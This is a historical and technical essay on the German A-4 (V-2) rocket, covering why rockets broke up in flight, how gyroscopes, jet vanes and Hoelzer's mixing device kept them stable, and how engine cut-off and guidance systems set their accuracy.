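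The first successful flight did not reveal this problem. Rockets launched from Peenemünde fell into the Baltic, up to 190 km away, where a break-up in the last few seconds was hard to see. From late 1943 the army fired A-4s from Blizna in occupied Poland, in the first trials with live warheads against targets on land. By mid-March 1944, only four of the 26 that had launched successfully had reached the target area in satisfactory condition. Break-up in the air was the main cause of the failures and led the Germans to suspend production.

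### Finding the cause of the air bursts

The engineers first suspected too much pressure in the alcohol tank, but by April 1944, after five months of firing, they still had not found the cause. Dornberger and von Braun then set up camp in the middle of the target zone to watch the rockets come down.

Heat was another suspected cause of the break-ups. The tanks still contained some alcohol and up to several hundred kilograms of oxygen after cut-off, and a leak could have brought both into contact with the hot skin. The engineers packed glass wool between the tanks and the shell. According to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, this reduced the proportion of premature bursts "to less than one-third". That could mean less than a third of all rockets or less than a third of the earlier rate, but the two are close. If all 22 unsatisfactory flights at Blizna were break-ups, the earlier rate was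 85 per cent, and a third of that is 28 per cent.

Perring also mentions glass wool around the oxygen tank, but he thought it was there to reduce evaporation. Von Braun told interrogators that the team had tried insulating the tank for that purpose and had lost even more oxygen while filling it, because the insulation itself had to cool down. The glass wool in the finished rockets was therefore more likely meant to prevent air bursts.

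Perring's own explanation was that air had entered the alcohol tank through a pipe from the nose. The pipe used the rocket's forward motion to keep the tank pressurized, and he calculated that air at its mouth might approach 1,000 °C. This cause is unlikely because the control system closed the pipe 40 seconds into the climb, when the rocket was moving at less than 650 m/s and the air would have reached only about 150 °C. The hot air of the descent could have entered only if the pipe's valve had leaked or broken.

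Some of the Peenemünde staff described a more mechanical failure to Gollin. The shell was not airtight, so the uneven air pressure along the outside also built up inside and pushed the tanks towards the tail. This could tear a tank from its mountings, and alcohol and oxygen could then mix against hot steel. The team built about a hundred tanks that hung in broad steel straps instead of from connections welded to the skin, but judged them too heavy for service.

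According to the official history, the engineers eventually traced the bursts to a structural weakness and cured them by reinforcing the front of the hull with a steel casing, which they nicknamed "tin trousers". This diagnosis has the best support because its remedy worked better than the earlier ones, but it doesn't entirely rule out the other diagnoses. Heat would have weakened a shell that was already too thin, which may be why glass wool helped. A shell that opened at the front would also have let in air to push against the tanks.

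The casing could have been light. A steel sleeve 1 mm thick, covering 2 metres of the rocket's length, would weigh about 80 kg and reduce its range by about 8 km. The difficulty was finding out where to put it.

The new casing did not fully cure the bursts. On 30 August 1944, only nine days before the first attack on London, a unit received orders to test eighty rockets fitted with it. Later tests confirmed that the casing made bursts less likely, but some A-4s still broke up over Britain. A few of these may have been older rockets without it. Perring said in October 1945 that nobody had explained the exact cause, and Gollin could not tell whether the German engineers were uncertain or unwilling to say.

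When a rocket burst in flight, the warhead often flew on alone and exploded when it hit the ground. This required a fuse that could survive the break-up without going off, so Dornberger reluctantly accepted a less sensitive one, which made the warhead less destructive.

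## Keeping the rocket stable in flight

A rocket does not hold its direction by itself, and the A-4's shell could survive the climb only if the rocket flew almost exactly nose first. Pressure from the oncoming air peaked at about 66,000 pascals during the climb. If the rocket had been flying broadside, that pressure would have produced a force equal to the weight of roughly 130 tonnes, five times the engine's thrust.

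### Gyroscopes and rudders on paper

Tsiolkovskiy recognized in 1903 that an engine turns a rocket as well as pushing it unless the thrust passes exactly through the rocket's centre of mass. He thought exact alignment impossible, because the rocket's contents move and nobody can fix the direction of the thrust precisely. Rudders could correct the turn in the air. For flight above the atmosphere, he proposed shifting a small weight inside the rocket, which would move the centre of mass to the other side of the line of thrust and turn the rocket back.

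He doubted that a pilot could do this by hand and looked for an automatic device. A pendulum seems the obvious choice, but he explained why it fails. Gravity accelerates the pendulum and the rocket equally, so it has no effect on the angle between them. In flight the pendulum responds only to the thrust, and it lines up with the rocket's own axis however far the rocket leans. (It does work on the launch pad, where the ground holds the rocket up.)

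Instead he suggested a magnetic needle, a lens that cast an image of the Sun onto a sensitive surface, or a small chamber containing two rapidly spinning discs. A spinning disc keeps its direction in space if its mounting lets the rocket turn freely around it. When the rocket turned, springs attached to the chamber would switch on an electric current, which would move the weight. For steering, he also considered swivelling the mouth of the explosion tube, but thought rudders mounted beside it would be simplest. A plate in the exhaust would stop the rocket from rolling (spinning about its long axis).

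The other theorists had similar devices in mind. Oberth's small rocket had control fins, and in 1919 Goddard referred his readers to his patent for a gyroscope that would keep the rocket's head from rotating.

Tsiolkovskiy named most of the parts that later steered the A-4, including gyroscopes, electric signals and rudders in the exhaust. He wrote much less about how they would work together. He expected the rocket to swing from side to side while its average direction stayed the same, but he did not ask whether the swings would die out or grow.

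### Why a rocket tips over

The sideways force of the air on a tilted rocket acts, in effect, at a single point, the centre of pressure. If that point is behind the centre of mass, the air pushes the tail back into line, as it does with an arrow, but if it is in front, the air pushes the nose further over. On a slender body without fins, most of the sideways force acts on the nose, so the centre of pressure is well forward, and adding fins at the tail moves it back.

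But fins need fast-moving air to work. The A-4 gained about 10 m/s of speed each second after take-off, so after three seconds the pressure of the oncoming air was only about 540 pascals, less than a hundredth of its later peak. Wind also matters most at low speed. In a side wind of 10 m/s, the air meets a rocket at an angle of 45 degrees when it is rising at 10 m/s, but only 1 degree when it is rising at 600 m/s.

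In his conference paper *The control system of the V-2 rocket* (1956), Otto Müller explains that air rudders alone would have taken so long to become effective that wind and uneven thrust could have turned the rocket through 90 degrees first. The jet vanes avoided this delay because the exhaust passed them at about 2,000 m/s from the start.

Thin air was a smaller problem for the A-4 than for a rocket going into orbit, because the A-4 was moving so fast at cut-off that the dynamic pressure was still about 20,000 pascals. But its speed also made it less stable. Above the speed of sound, pressure waves cannot travel ahead of the rocket to move the air aside. As speed rises further, the force on a fin for each degree of tilt falls, while the force on the nose changes much less, so the centre of pressure moves forward.

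At the same time, the emptying tanks shift the centre of mass. Otto Müller reports that the distance between the two points changed by a factor of ten during the A-4's flight. The control system therefore had to handle a rocket whose response kept changing.

### Two conditions for stable flight

A simple model shows what the control system has to do. Let θ be the rocket's tilt away from its intended direction and δ the angle of the vanes. Then

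θ″ = aθ − bδ

where θ″ is the angular acceleration, a measures how strongly the air turns a tilted rocket further over, and b measures how strongly the vanes turn it back. (If fins make the rocket stable by themselves, a is negative.) Suppose that a is 1 and b is 5, both per second squared. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements of the A-4. If the vanes stay centred, a tilt of 1 degree grows to 10 degrees in three seconds.

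Now let the vanes respond both to the tilt and to the turning rate, θ′:

δ = k₁θ + k₂θ′

The gain k₁ is the number of degrees of vane for each degree of tilt, and k₂ is the number of degrees of vane for each degree per second of turning. Substituting this into the first equation gives

θ″ + bk₂θ′ + (bk₁ − a)θ = 0

which also describes a weight on a spring with friction. The spring pulls the weight back only if

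bk₁ > a.

For each degree of tilt, the vanes must turn the rocket back more strongly than the air turns it over. If k₁ is below 0.2 in the example, the rocket still falls over, but more slowly. Vanes may fail this condition because they are too small or their motors turn them too little.

The turning-rate term acts as the friction. Without it, the rocket is still turning when it gets back to its intended direction, so it swings past and tilts the other way. With ideal vanes it would go on swinging by the same amount for ever. Real vanes lag behind the signal, because a motor needs time to move them. If the lag is τ, so that τδ′ + δ = k₁θ + k₂θ′, stability also requires

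k₂ > τk₁.

The condition k₂ > τk₁ follows from a general stability test that the mathematician Edward Routh published in 1877. A vane that responds late is still pushing in the direction that was right a moment earlier. As the rocket swings back towards the centre, that push adds to its speed and makes the next swing wider. The turning rate θ′ can compensate for the delay τ because τθ′ is roughly the change in tilt over that time. A signal of k₁(θ + τθ′) therefore roughly matches the tilt the rocket will have when the vane moves. Setting k₂ equal to τk₁ just cancels the lag, and a larger k₂ damps the swings.

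If the lag is a tenth of a second and k₁ is 1, then with no response to turning rate (k₂ = 0), each full swing is about twice as wide as the one before. If k₂ is 0.4 seconds instead, each swing is less than a tenth as wide as the last.

The second condition contains neither a nor b, the two quantities that change as the rocket climbs. One setting of the gains can therefore satisfy it for the whole flight, provided that k₁ is also large enough for the worst moment. According to Otto Müller, the A-4's designers found settings that worked unchanged from lift-off to cut-off, which kept the equipment simple. They could not raise the gains indefinitely, because the vanes can turn only so far and a long, thin shell bends, which disturbs the gyroscopes.

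Tsiolkovskiy had access to this mathematics but not to the values of a, b and τ, which engineers could get only from wind tunnels, vane motors and flights.

### A heavy wheel

The German army's first rockets had no vanes. The A-1 carried a large gyroscope in its nose. The gyroscope and its electric motors weighed 41 kg, more than a quarter of the rocket's lift-off weight. Schulze records that later studies found the rocket nose-heavy. Weight in the nose helps an arrow fly straight, so he may mean that the A-1 would have turned too sharply into the wind, but the rocket never flew, so this was never tested.

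The A-2 carried its gyroscope between the oxygen and the fuel. F. K. Mueller, in *A History of Inertial Guidance*, says that the gyroscope's axle was fixed rigidly to the rocket and that the gyroscope spun without power during the flight, holding the rocket straight by "brute force". Both A-2s were launched in December 1934 from guide towers, which supported them during the first slow moments. They climbed about 2 km or more.

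If something tries to tip a spinning wheel's axle, the axle moves slowly at right angles to the push, a motion called precession. A spinning wheel in a rocket thus turns a quick fall in one direction into a slow drift in another, but it does not push the rocket back upright. That may be good enough for a burn of 16 seconds. The wheel also resists deliberate turns, and a long-range rocket has to lean over towards its target. If the A-4 had carried a wheel that made up the same share of its weight as in the A-1, the wheel would have weighed about 3.4 tonnes, more than three times as much as the warhead.

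### Goddard's vanes

By then Goddard was already using a small gyroscope to move vanes. According to Clark University, a rocket he tested on 19 April 1932 had eight vanes, four in the exhaust and four in the air stream. It flew for five seconds and reached 135 feet (41 metres). F. K. Mueller credits Goddard with the first rocket in which a gyroscope moved jet vanes, but dates it to spring 1935, three years too late. Goddard also tried a pendulum, which failed, as Tsiolkovskiy's argument implied it would.

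The 1935 flights went much further. The rocket Goddard launched on 28 March weighed 35.6 kg, according to This Day in Aviation's *28 March 1935*, and its gyroscope controlled vanes in the exhaust. It rose 4,800 feet (1.5 km) and travelled 2.5 miles (4 km), according to F. K. Mueller. Goddard flew rockets of this series fourteen times that year. Smithsonian Magazine's *Reaching Toward Space* quotes his summary, in which the best of them rose a little over a mile and exceeded 700 miles per hour, close to the speed of sound.

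F. K. Mueller believed that Goddard's rocket had a mechanism to tilt it from vertical to horizontal flight, but Air & Space Magazine's *Robert Goddard Was the Father of American Rocketry* maintains that the gyroscope served only to stabilize vertical research flights. The magazine's version is more plausible, because Goddard wanted height and had little reason to send a rocket sideways. If so, the control was only partly successful, since the rocket traveled nearly three times as far as it climbed and therefore leaned well away from the vertical.

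Goddard flew gyroscope-controlled jet vanes more than two years before the German army tried them. The Germans gained nothing from this because each side worked in secret.

### The A-3 failures

For the A-3, von Braun's team replaced the single gyroscope wheel with an elaborate control system. Three rate gyros measured how fast the rocket was turning about each axis. Other gyroscopes steadied a platform about two axes. Accelerometers on the platform, each a weight held between springs, measured sideways motion. The system moved four vanes of molybdenum and tungsten in the exhaust. In principle, it could supply everything the stability conditions require.

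The team launched the rockets from the Greifswalder Oie, a small island in the Baltic. The first, on 4 December 1937, took off perfectly. After three seconds its parachute came out and pulled it to one side, and after 6.5 seconds the engine stopped. The rocket fell 300 metres from the launch site and exploded. The second, two days later, also released its parachute after three seconds and was lost.

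The engineers then removed the parachute, which tested whether it had caused the crashes. The third rocket still turned sideways on 8 December, and its engine cut out. The fourth did the same on 11 December. The early parachute release was therefore probably a result of the rocket's turning rather than the cause. McCutcheon also explains it this way, and says the control system responded too slowly to hold the rocket on course.

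Vanes that were too slow would break the second stability condition and make the rocket swing more and more widely. Schulze's short entries instead describe a turn to one side, which the model predicts for vanes that are too weak. The vanes may have been both too slow and too weak. F. K. Mueller thought the principle was sound but too complex for the instruments of the time. Schulze's count of four launches is better than Mueller's five, because Schulze worked from the Peenemünde documents and gives a date for each launch.

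The A-3's fins were a separate problem. They were small, and a ring that held an antenna joined them at the tail. As a rocket climbs, the outside pressure falls and the exhaust spreads wider. McCutcheon lists damage to the fins and ring from the hot jet among the A-3's faults. None of Schulze's four rockets seems to have climbed high enough for this to happen, so the engineers more likely discovered the danger by calculation or in ground tests.

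### Models, wind tunnels and the A-5

The team put the A-4 aside and designed the A-5, keeping the A-3's engine but changing almost everything else. The first fully equipped A-5 flew in October 1939, twenty-two months after the last A-3.

The rocket's fins had to work both below and above the speed of sound. Larger fins move the centre of pressure back, but they add weight and drag, and they turn the rocket more strongly into the wind. Germany had only one supersonic wind tunnel, according to McCutcheon, so the team also tested the fins on free-flying models 1.6 metres long and 20 cm across.

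Hellmuth Walter, who later supplied the A-4's steam plant, built a powered version. It weighed 47 kg, and its hydrogen peroxide engine produced 120 kg of thrust for 15 seconds. Aircraft dropped other models, which had no engine and weighed 250 kg, nearly as much as solid iron of the same shape. The weight helped because air resistance slows a heavy body less than a light one, and even without resistance a body must fall almost 6 km to reach the speed of sound.

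The sources disagree about which tests came first. McCutcheon dates the powered model tests to September 1938 and the drop tests to a year later. Schulze dates the drops to the summer of 1938 and the launches of unguided models to March 1939. If Schulze is right, the team had results from both kinds of test well before the first full-sized A-5 flew, but by McCutcheon's dates the first drops came only a few weeks before that flight.

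The engineers replaced the metal vanes with graphite ones. Exhaust gas that stops against the front edge of a vane heats up almost to the temperature of the combustion chamber, which was about 2,650 °C in the A-4. Molybdenum melts at about 2,620 °C. Graphite does not melt at ordinary pressures, but it slowly burns away.

That loss mattered because the vane motors were weak. A small motor can turn a vane only if the gas pushes about equally in front of and behind its pivot, so that the two forces nearly cancel. If the front edge wears away, the forces become unbalanced, and the motor may stall or respond late. Otto Müller says it took many trials to find a shape that stayed balanced as it eroded throughout the burn. He thought that designing air vanes to stay balanced from a standstill to six times the speed of sound would have taken too long.

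Three firms supplied rival control systems for the A-5, each able to hold the rocket's attitude and steer it along a planned path. F. K. Mueller describes one in which three gyroscopes kept a platform steady about all three axes, while rate gyros above it measured how fast the rocket turned. Aluminium rods connected the control package to the vanes. This system was simpler overall than the A-3's, even though it steadied the platform about a third axis that the A-3's had not.

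The first two A-5s climbed straight up to more than 8 km and came down by parachute. The third, also in October 1939, leaned over to 45 degrees as planned. Schulze counts 70 to 80 launches by late 1942, or about two a month. The team repaired some of the rockets and flew them again. Over this series of flights, the engineers could change the control equipment and still examine the rockets afterwards, which neither Goddard's work nor the A-3 tests had allowed.

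### Steering the A-4

The standard A-4 needed only two gyroscopes to hold its direction. One sensed roll and yaw (turning left or right), and the other sensed pitch, the tilt towards the target. To make the rocket lean over, the first versions slowly turned the pitch gyroscope. Later ones instead moved the zero point from which the system measured tilt, which gave better results. In the laboratory these gyroscopes drifted by no more than 0.1 to 0.2 degrees a minute, about the same as the 10 degrees an hour that F. K. Mueller gives for early aircraft gyroscopes. Drift this small hardly affects stability over a one-minute burn.

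The vane motors also came from aircraft autopilots, but they were less suitable. The signal to such a motor set how fast the vane moved, not the angle at which it stopped. Otto Müller blamed the motors' low performance for preventing really good yaw control on the A-4. The designers still made the control respond to tilt as strongly as they could while keeping the rocket's swings damped. Müller gives figures for the vertical plane, where neither the rocket's tilt from its intended direction nor its angle to the oncoming air ever exceeded 3 degrees.

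A rocket that responds strongly to tilt holds its direction tightly, but wind makes it drift downwind. A finned rocket without control turns into the wind, and its engine then drives it upwind. At a setting between these two, the wind has no sideways effect. The designers did not use that setting because their calculations showed that the strongest response gave the best accuracy against all the sideways disturbances combined.

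Roll was harder to control. Two opposite vanes push the tail sideways when they turn the same way and roll the rocket when they turn in opposite directions. The jet vanes were close to the rocket's axis, so they had little leverage in roll. The designers added small vanes in the outside air stream, but these were not enough either. A slightly crooked fin twists the rocket throughout the climb, and under the simple rule δ = k₁θ + k₂θ′ the vanes can resist a constant twist only while the rocket stays a little out of line. The engineers therefore added trim rudders that responded to the accumulated error and kept moving until the rocket was back in line. These made roll control slightly less stable, but still acceptable to the designers. The A-4 launched on 13 June 1942 nevertheless rolled through full turns.

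### Hoelzer's mixing computer

Every version of this system needed the rocket's turning rate as well as its tilt. The A-3 and A-5 measured the rate with rate gyros. Helmut Hoelzer, an electrical engineer recruited to Peenemünde in autumn 1939 to work on radio control, obtained it from the tilt signal alone. Ulmann explains how in *Von der Raketensteuerung zum Analogrechner* ("From Rocket Control to the Analogue Computer").

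A sliding contact on the gyroscope produced a voltage U in proportion to the tilt. A capacitor passes current only while the voltage across it is changing, and the current is C × dU/dt, where C is the size of the capacitor. If the tilt voltage feeds a capacitor, the current through it is therefore a measure of the turning rate. A resistor R beside the capacitor passes a second current, U/R, which measures the tilt itself. Together they come to

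(1/R) × (U + RC × dU/dt).

This has the same form as k₁θ + k₂θ′, and the ratio of k₂ to k₁ is R times C. A resistor of 400,000 ohms and a capacitor of one microfarad give a ratio of 0.4 seconds, the value that damped the swings in the example above. The formula is approximate because the next part of the circuit also resists the current. An engineer could change the damping by swapping one small component.

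Hoelzer's full equation had six terms. Three came from the gyroscopes: the tilt, the turning rate and the angular acceleration. The vane motors may explain why the third was included. If a signal sets a vane's speed instead of its angle, the turning rate affects the angle as tilt otherwise would, and the angular acceleration provides the damping. On rockets that used radio to measure how far they had strayed from their path, that measurement supplied the other three terms.

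Finding a signal's rate of change also magnifies any rapid noise in it. An error of 0.01 degrees that repeats fifty times a second looks like a turning rate of about 3 degrees per second. The gyroscope signals were clean enough for Hoelzer to take their rate of change twice, but he took that of the noisier radio signal only once.

The signals were too weak to drive the vane motors, and the amplifiers of the time did not handle slowly changing voltages well. Each later stage amplified any small drift in the first, which in a rocket would have turned the vanes when nothing was wrong. Hoelzer borrowed the ring modulator, a circuit from telephone engineering, to convert the signal into alternating current, which he could amplify without drift and then convert back. His circuit used small copper-oxide diodes, which were lighter, cheaper and sturdier than vacuum tubes.

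The result was the *Mischgerät*, or mixing device, a steel frame of plug-in units that combined the signals and controlled the vane motors. To control roll as well as yaw, it sent the roll signal to both yaw amplifiers, reversed in one, so that the two vanes turned in opposite directions.

Ulmann credits the mixing device with making it possible to use the A-4 successfully. This probably goes too far if it means the rocket could not have been stable without the device, because the A-5 flew under control in October 1939, when Hoelzer had only just arrived. Ulmann's argument about cost is stronger. Separate instruments for each term would have been heavy, expensive and hard to maintain, and the army would have lost a full set with every rocket it fired.

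Hoelzer had conceived the basic circuits in 1935, according to *Helmut Hoelzer's Fully Electronic Analog Computer*, a web summary of a 1985 article by James Tomayko. In 1941 he and an assistant used them to build a general-purpose computer that the team could set up to simulate a rocket in flight. Engineers could then vary a and b as they would change during a climb and see whether the swings died out, without using a rocket for each trial.

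## Guiding the rocket to a distant target

A rocket that holds its planned direction perfectly can still miss its target, because where it lands also depends on when the engine stops. Near the end of its burn, the A-4 gained about 50 m/s every second. If the engine ran one second too long on a flight of 200 km, the rocket overshot by about 13 km.

### What cut-off decides

Once the engine stops, the jet vanes have no exhaust to deflect, and the air soon becomes too thin for fins or rudders to change the rocket's path. The rocket then flies like a shell for nearly four minutes. Its position and velocity at cut-off determine where it lands, apart from small changes from drag and wind on the way down.

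A rocket's range grows roughly with the square of its speed, so at 1,500 m/s an extra 1 m/s adds about 270 metres to a 200 km flight. An extra 1 m/s sideways moves the impact about 230 metres, because the rocket keeps drifting for the whole free flight. A rocket that is 1 km too high at engine cut-off lands about 0.9 km too far away.

A rocket whose path points one degree too far left misses by 3.5 km, but one degree too steep shortens the range by little more than 100 metres if the planned angle is the one for greatest range, because range barely changes near its maximum. For a body released at 1,500 m/s and a height of 30 km, the best angle is about 48 degrees from the vertical. Otto Müller gives 49 degrees in *The control system of the V-2 rocket*. The A-4's designers could therefore let a timer tilt the rocket and treat range, to a first approximation, as depending on speed alone.

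### Stopping the engine in two steps

The Peenemünde engineers wanted to limit the miss to 0.1 per cent of the range, or 200 metres in 200 km, according to Ernst Steinhoff (1977), in *Development of the German A-4 Guidance and Control System, 1939–1945*, a memoir of his work there. If R is the range and v the speed at cut-off, then

ΔR / R ≈ 2 × Δv / v

so an error of 0.1 per cent in range allows an error of only 0.05 per cent in speed, or 0.75 m/s. At 5 g (five times the acceleration of gravity, or 49 m/s²), the rocket gains that much in 15 milliseconds.

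An engine that burns 130 kg of propellant a second keeps producing thrust after the shutdown signal, because its valves take time to close and liquid that has already passed them continues to burn. Engineers could compensate for a constant delay by sending the signal earlier, but the delay varied with the thrust, the speed of the valves, and the resistance of the pipes, injector and cooling jacket. A variation of a twentieth of a second either way would change the speed by about 2.5 m/s and the range by about 650 metres.

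The A-4 therefore shut down in two steps. The first signal cut the thrust from about 30 tons to 8, and the second stopped the engine when the rocket reached the right speed. For a rocket weighing about 4.5 tonnes, 8 tons of thrust leaves an acceleration of about 0.9 g after gravity and drag. Steinhoff remembers the acceleration as close to zero, which would have required a thrust of about 4 tons. At 0.9 g, the same variation of a twentieth of a second changes the range by only about 120 metres. The team also developed valves that closed faster.

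### The professors' verdict

Determining the rocket's speed to within 0.75 m/s was more difficult. In autumn 1939, Steinhoff recalls, the team invited leading German and Austrian professors to Peenemünde, lectured them on conditions in flight and showed them engine tests. The professors concluded unanimously that the 0.1 per cent goal was beyond the state of the art and therefore impossible. The team asked them to think again, and three months later five of them returned with proposed solutions.

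Steinhoff illustrates why the professors were so pessimistic by describing a flight from Berlin in 1930. The aircraft carried a gyro-stabilized platform with accelerometers, and a mechanism added up their readings to give the aircraft's position. The crew gave up after three hours, when the instruments showed a position somewhere in Australia although they could see that they were near the Dutch border.

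An instrument error small enough to overlook could have caused this. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount a, the position error after a time t is ½at². An a of only 0.24 m/s² produces an error of 14,000 km in three hours. A platform tilted by 1.4 degrees is enough to cause this, because the accelerometer then registers a small part of the support against gravity as forward acceleration. Over a burn of 65 seconds, the same fault produces an error of only 500 metres in position and 16 m/s in speed. That is still twenty times the A-4's tolerance, but not hopeless. According to Steinhoff, it took another thirty years of costly development before airliners could navigate this way for seven to ten hours and stay within one or two kilometres.

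Steinhoff told the story of the professors at a history conference in 1972, thirty-three years after the event, and it flatters the young engineers who persisted after being told no. He does not name the five who came back. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons* confirms that universities helped the programme after war broke out, and two of the professors Steinhoff thanks, Theodor Buchhold and Carl Wagner, designed one of the A-4's cut-off devices. But Steinhoff's memory is the only source for the professors' unanimous verdict.

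The verdict was also right about the figure of 0.1 per cent, since no series of A-4 firings came near it. Steinhoff writes at one point that the team achieved this objective, but he may be thinking of the errors the engineers calculated for their components. The results of actual firings were more than ten times worse.

### What theory had to offer

Inertial guidance uses only measurements made inside the vehicle. Duncan (1964), in *1964 State of the Art Navigation, Guidance and Control*, describes it as a special problem in classical mechanics for the theorist and a supreme challenge in making precise instruments for the engineer. The mechanics had been available since Newton. Adding up acceleration over time gives velocity, and adding up velocity over time gives distance.

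The writers on spaceflight had little reason to work on guidance instruments. The devices Tsiolkovskiy suggested in 1903 would have shown which way a rocket was pointing but not how fast it was going. Goddard wanted his rockets to reach high altitudes, so it mattered little where they landed as long as no one was hurt. Flights to other planets would have needed even more precise guidance than a weapon, as F. K. Mueller points out, but no one was close to attempting them.

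Johann Maria Boykow, a former actor and naval officer, came closest to a published design. His 1938 American patent shows a platform held steady by three gyroscopes, with two accelerometers on top, much like the inertial systems of the 1960s. Boykow worked with the Peenemünde group for a time, but Duncan says that he contributed little to solving its many practical problems and credits others, including Buchhold, with that work. Boykow's arrangement was right, but its parts were not yet accurate enough.

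### Measuring speed inside the rocket

F. K. Mueller designed the integrating accelerometer that most A-4s carried. It was a gyroscope with its weight deliberately off centre. When the rocket accelerated, the extra weight lagged behind and tried to tip the gyroscope, which responded by turning slowly at right angles to the push. If m is the unbalanced mass, l its distance from the pivot, a the acceleration and H the angular momentum of the spinning wheel, the rate of turn is

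Ω = m × l × a / H

Since m, l and H are constant, the total angle through which the gyroscope turns is proportional to the speed gained, so the device needed no separate mechanism to add up the acceleration. A contact arm sent the cut-off signal when the gyroscope reached the angle the crew had set before launch, and a small motor counteracted friction. F. K. Mueller calls the device very simple and reliable. He was judging his own invention, but its use in most A-4 flights supports his judgment.

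Buchhold and Wagner used chemistry instead. In their device, acceleration moved a small copper slug on a pivoted arm, and an electric current pushed it back. Stronger acceleration required more current. The same current flowed through a cell and removed silver from one of its electrodes. When the silver was gone, the voltage jumped and triggered the cut-off.

Before launch, technicians deposited the silver by tilting the accelerometer so that a known fraction of gravity acted on it for a set time. Steinhoff gives a charging time of 1,682 seconds, which at a tenth of gravity stores a speed of 1,650 m/s. A timing error of a tenth of a second would change that speed by only 0.1 m/s. The method also cancelled some sensor error, because a sensor that read 1 per cent too high did so both while charging and in flight. The cancellation was not perfect, since a sensor may behave differently at a tenth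 of gravity and at several times gravity.

Neither device could sense gravity, for the same reason that a pendulum cannot show the vertical in flight. The engineers therefore calculated how much speed the rocket would lose to gravity during a normal burn and adjusted the cut-off setting to account for it. Otto Müller notes that this correction is exact only if the burn lasts as long as planned.

This limitation could cause a large error. An engine with 3 per cent too little thrust would need about two more seconds to produce the same accelerometer reading, and in that time gravity would reduce the rocket's speed by a further 13 m/s. The rocket would fall roughly 3 km short even with a perfect accelerometer. Selecting and matching engine parts reduced such differences in thrust, so accuracy depended partly on the people who tested pumps and valves.

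### Why the gyroscopes could drift

Before launching a standard A-4, crews levelled the mounting that held its two gyroscopes and used an optical sight to point one edge of the mounting at the target. A pointing error of a tenth of a degree by itself moved the impact by 350 metres.

The gyroscopes' drift of about 10 degrees an hour hardly affected stability, but it also turned the rocket off course. In a three-hour flight it would add up to 30 degrees. In a burn of 65 seconds it comes to

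10 × 65 / 3,600 ≈ 0.18 degrees.

The drift starts from zero, so the rocket's course at cut-off is wrong by only about half as much, or 0.1 degrees. At 200 km, that moves the impact about 350 metres to one side, which is nearly twice what the 0.1 per cent goal allowed but small compared with the A-4's actual errors of several kilometres.

The gyroscopes drifted more in flight than on the bench. If a gyroscope's centre of gravity is slightly off its pivot, acceleration makes it turn. F. K. Mueller's accelerometer relied on this effect, but here it was unwanted. The forces during the burn averaged nearly four times gravity, so if imbalance caused all of the drift measured in the laboratory, the sideways miss would grow to a kilometre or more. Otto Müller gives this effect as one reason the standard gyroscopes could not provide high precision.

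In gyroscopes made for aircraft, small pendulums pulled the gyroscope back to the vertical, which works in steady flight but not in a rocket that is accelerating hard. Steinhoff writes that with the pendulums switched off, the drift became intolerable. The engineers had to modify the instruments to hold the vertical unaided.

### Measuring from the ground

Radio offered a way to avoid drift. Signals sent back by a rocket moving away from a radio station arrive at a slightly lower frequency, and the difference shows the rocket's speed. The team first considered putting one transmitter on the ground and another in the rocket, but their frequencies would have had to stay extremely close. At 50 million cycles a second, a speed error of 0.75 m/s corresponds to a frequency difference of only about a tenth of a cycle a second. The engineers instead had the rocket receive the ground signal, multiply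 its frequency and return it. The ground station multiplied its own signal in the same way and compared the two, so any drift in the transmitter's frequency affected both.

Precise measurement conflicted with a fast response, because counting cycles accurately takes time and the rocket gained 0.75 m/s every 15 milliseconds. Air Marshal Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, wrote in his dispatch in The London Gazette (1948) that the Germans controlled range by radio in some later attacks, but less accurately than with their usual methods.

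Radio was more successful at controlling direction. A ground transmitter marked a vertical plane towards the target, and a receiver in the rocket measured how far the rocket had strayed to either side. Hoelzer's mixing device then steered it back. Because the beam gave the rocket's position directly, small errors did not build up as they did in a gyroscope. The team tested the equipment in aircraft before putting it in rockets.

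F. K. Mueller reports that the radio beam reduced the sideways error to about 800 metres at 200 km. But it needed a suitable site for the transmitter, and *The Long-Range Rocket*, a later chapter of the British official history, records that the Germans never generally adopted it. They had also worried that an enemy could jam radio guidance, which was one reason they developed inertial methods at the same time. The British sent aircraft to jam signals to the rockets, but most A-4s did not use radio signals for guidance.

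### The stabilized platform

The most advanced A-4 system resembled Boykow's design. Three gyroscopes held a platform steady while the rocket turned around it. When friction in the mounting pushed on the platform, a gyroscope began to turn and pushed back with equal force. After turning slightly, it closed a contact, and a motor took over opposing the friction. According to F. K. Mueller, the platform weighed 100 pounds (45 kg). Two pendulums took 20 to 30 minutes to level it before launch, and the crew switched them off just before lift-off.

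The platform kept the accelerometers pointing in fixed directions even as the rocket leaned over. In the version Steinhoff describes, the first accelerometer lay along the planned direction of flight at cut-off and measured speed. The second pointed from the launch site towards the planned cut-off position, and the system integrated its readings twice to get distance. If weak thrust had put the rocket in the wrong place, the system could change the speed at which the engine stopped. This corrected for long burns, which made a single accelerometer misleading.

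A third accelerometer measured sideways motion. It used a coil in a magnet's field, as a loudspeaker does, and a network of capacitors turned the coil's current into a measure of sideways speed and displacement. Otto Müller says the team could try this arrangement only once. That rocket landed 0.5 km to one side, which shows that the device could work but not how accurate it would usually be.

High acceleration bent the platform's supports and shifted its centre of gravity, which made it drift. Its ball bearings also had far too much friction, although they would have counted as nearly frictionless in industry. Steinhoff thought the accelerometers almost met their design goals, but that they and their electronics were not reliable enough.

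### How close the rockets came

F. K. Mueller gives the accuracy of the standard system as a circular probable error, the radius of a circle around the target within which half the rockets fall. For the platform, he and Otto Müller give separate errors along the line of flight and to the side. In each direction, half the rockets should miss by no more than the stated error. The table combines the two into a circular probable error, assuming that misses followed a bell curve in each direction.

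| System, at a range of about 200 km | Error in range | Error to the side | Circle containing half the rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of 0.1 per cent | 0.2 km | 0.2 km | – |
| Standard system | – | – | 5 km |
| Standard system with guide beam | – | 0.8 km | – |
| Platform, according to F. K. Mueller | 4.2 km | 2.4 km | 5.7 km |
| Platform, according to Otto Müller | 3.4 km | 2.7 km | 5.3 km |

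On these figures, the platform was no more accurate than the standard system. The two men may have used different sets of firings, and Otto Müller says that only a limited number of rockets were available. His results also come from rockets without the sideways accelerometer. Still, the table gives no evidence that a better instrument had already brought the A-4 close to its goal. Either the platform had not yet reached its expected accuracy, or the 5 km figure understates the standard system's error.

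Results in combat point to the second explanation. The Germans fired mostly from The Hague, some 310 km away, at a point about 900 metres east of Waterloo Station. If errors grow in proportion to range, an error of 5 km at 200 km becomes nearly 8 km at 310 km. The London Civil Defence Region extended very roughly 20 km from the centre, so nearly every rocket that worked should have landed inside it.

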